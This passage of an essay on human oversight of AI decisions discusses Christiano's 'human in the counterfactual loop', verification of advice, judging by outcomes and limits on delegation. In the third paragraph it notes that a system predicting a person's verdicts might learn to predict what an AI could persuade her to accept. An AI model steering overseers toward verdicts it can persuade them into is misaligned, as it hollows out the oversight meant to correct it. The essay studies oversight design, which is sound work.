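Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to keep human judgement in decisions that people have no time to review, which he calls a human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system needs a person's verdict, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. A person is actually consulted in a very small, randomly chosen share of cases, such as 0.001 per cent. That person receives the relevant context and gives a considered verdict, possibly long after the system has acted.

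The system must make its prediction without knowing the result of the draw, so the rare consultations are a fair test of all its predictions. If it makes ten million decisions a year, people review about 100 of them and can spend days on each. Christiano points out that if the predictions are good, any failure either comes from a wrong prediction or would have happened with a real person in charge. But even if all 100 reviews match the predictions, the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 300,000 decisions a year. An organisation would want to consult people more often where mistakes are serious.

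Counterfactual independence is about what a person could conclude without the AI. In Christiano's system, the AI predicts what a person would conclude, so human judgment still influences the system even though the person is almost never consulted. This also limits the system's accuracy, because a perfect predictor would reject any correct answer that the person would reject. In the thousand cases, a system that acted on perfect predictions of the overseer's unaided answers would get 750 right, while the AI alone would get 990. Predicting what she would say after a month with expert advisers would raise the limit but not remove it. Predicting what she would say after consulting an AI would raise it further, but the system might learn to predict what an AI could persuade her to accept.

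The proposal is therefore better suited to finding out what people would object to than to settling facts. An AI that buys and sells assets may know more about prices than its owner, but it can still ask whether she would object to a purchase as unethical or legally risky. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences. In an online discussion, a reader argued that an AI could predict the verdict of a human committee. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues took the argument seriously and accepted that this might change how much people need to be involved. A hospital could use the bleed tool's forecast as it stands and use predicted human verdicts only to judge whether a patient would accept the risks of treatment.

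### Verification, results or a limit on use

One response is to judge oversight by whether the human can verify the advice, rather than whether they could have reached it unaided. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people's contribution has to move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and oversight, although they see little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far. The ability to verify is the better standard for the Jacobian and Riemann results. It allows the useful advice but still excludes the emergency doctor, who can neither find a bleed nor check for one. An organisation can also test this ability by planting errors in the advice and recording whether people catch them.

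The standard's weakness is that people may learn to check answers largely by producing them. The engineers who learned a coding task with AI help did particularly badly at finding errors. An organisation that adopts this standard may therefore still have to let its staff do some of the work themselves. The standard also does not cover advice that nobody can verify.

Another response is to judge the whole arrangement by its results, as in the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of meaningful oversight. If patients do better when the hospital follows the bleed tool, it hardly matters that no radiologist could have made the predictions. This works best when there are many similar cases and the results arrive soon. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. If doctors treat everyone the tool flags and few of them bleed, either the treatment worked or the tool was wrong. The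 hospital would need a randomised trial to find out which, preferably before it relied on the tool.

Results are weakest as evidence about rare disasters. Showing that an AI causes fewer than one disaster per 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without a disaster, and a software update could make that record outdated. Results also cannot show whether a decision was legitimate. A defendant may reasonably want a judge who understands the reasons for the prison sentence, even if an algorithm's sentences lead to less crime.

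This is the best argument for keeping counterfactual independence as a limit on where AI may be used. The paper that safeaipro summarises draws a similar "boundary of delegation", reserving the final judgement for people in decisions such as sentencing, diagnosis and hiring. The limit has a serious drawback in diagnosis, where accuracy matters most to patients and later evidence often shows whether the diagnosis was right, and this drawback grows as the AI improves.

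The limit is easier to defend where nobody can check the advice, the AI has no relevant record and a mistake would be permanent. In such cases nobody knows whether the limit reduces accuracy, or by how much. The health authority could still let an AI draft its twenty-year plan, but commit irreversible spending only where its own planners can justify it without the forecast. For the rest, it could lease buildings for a few years at a time and renew the leases only if the predicted patients arrive.
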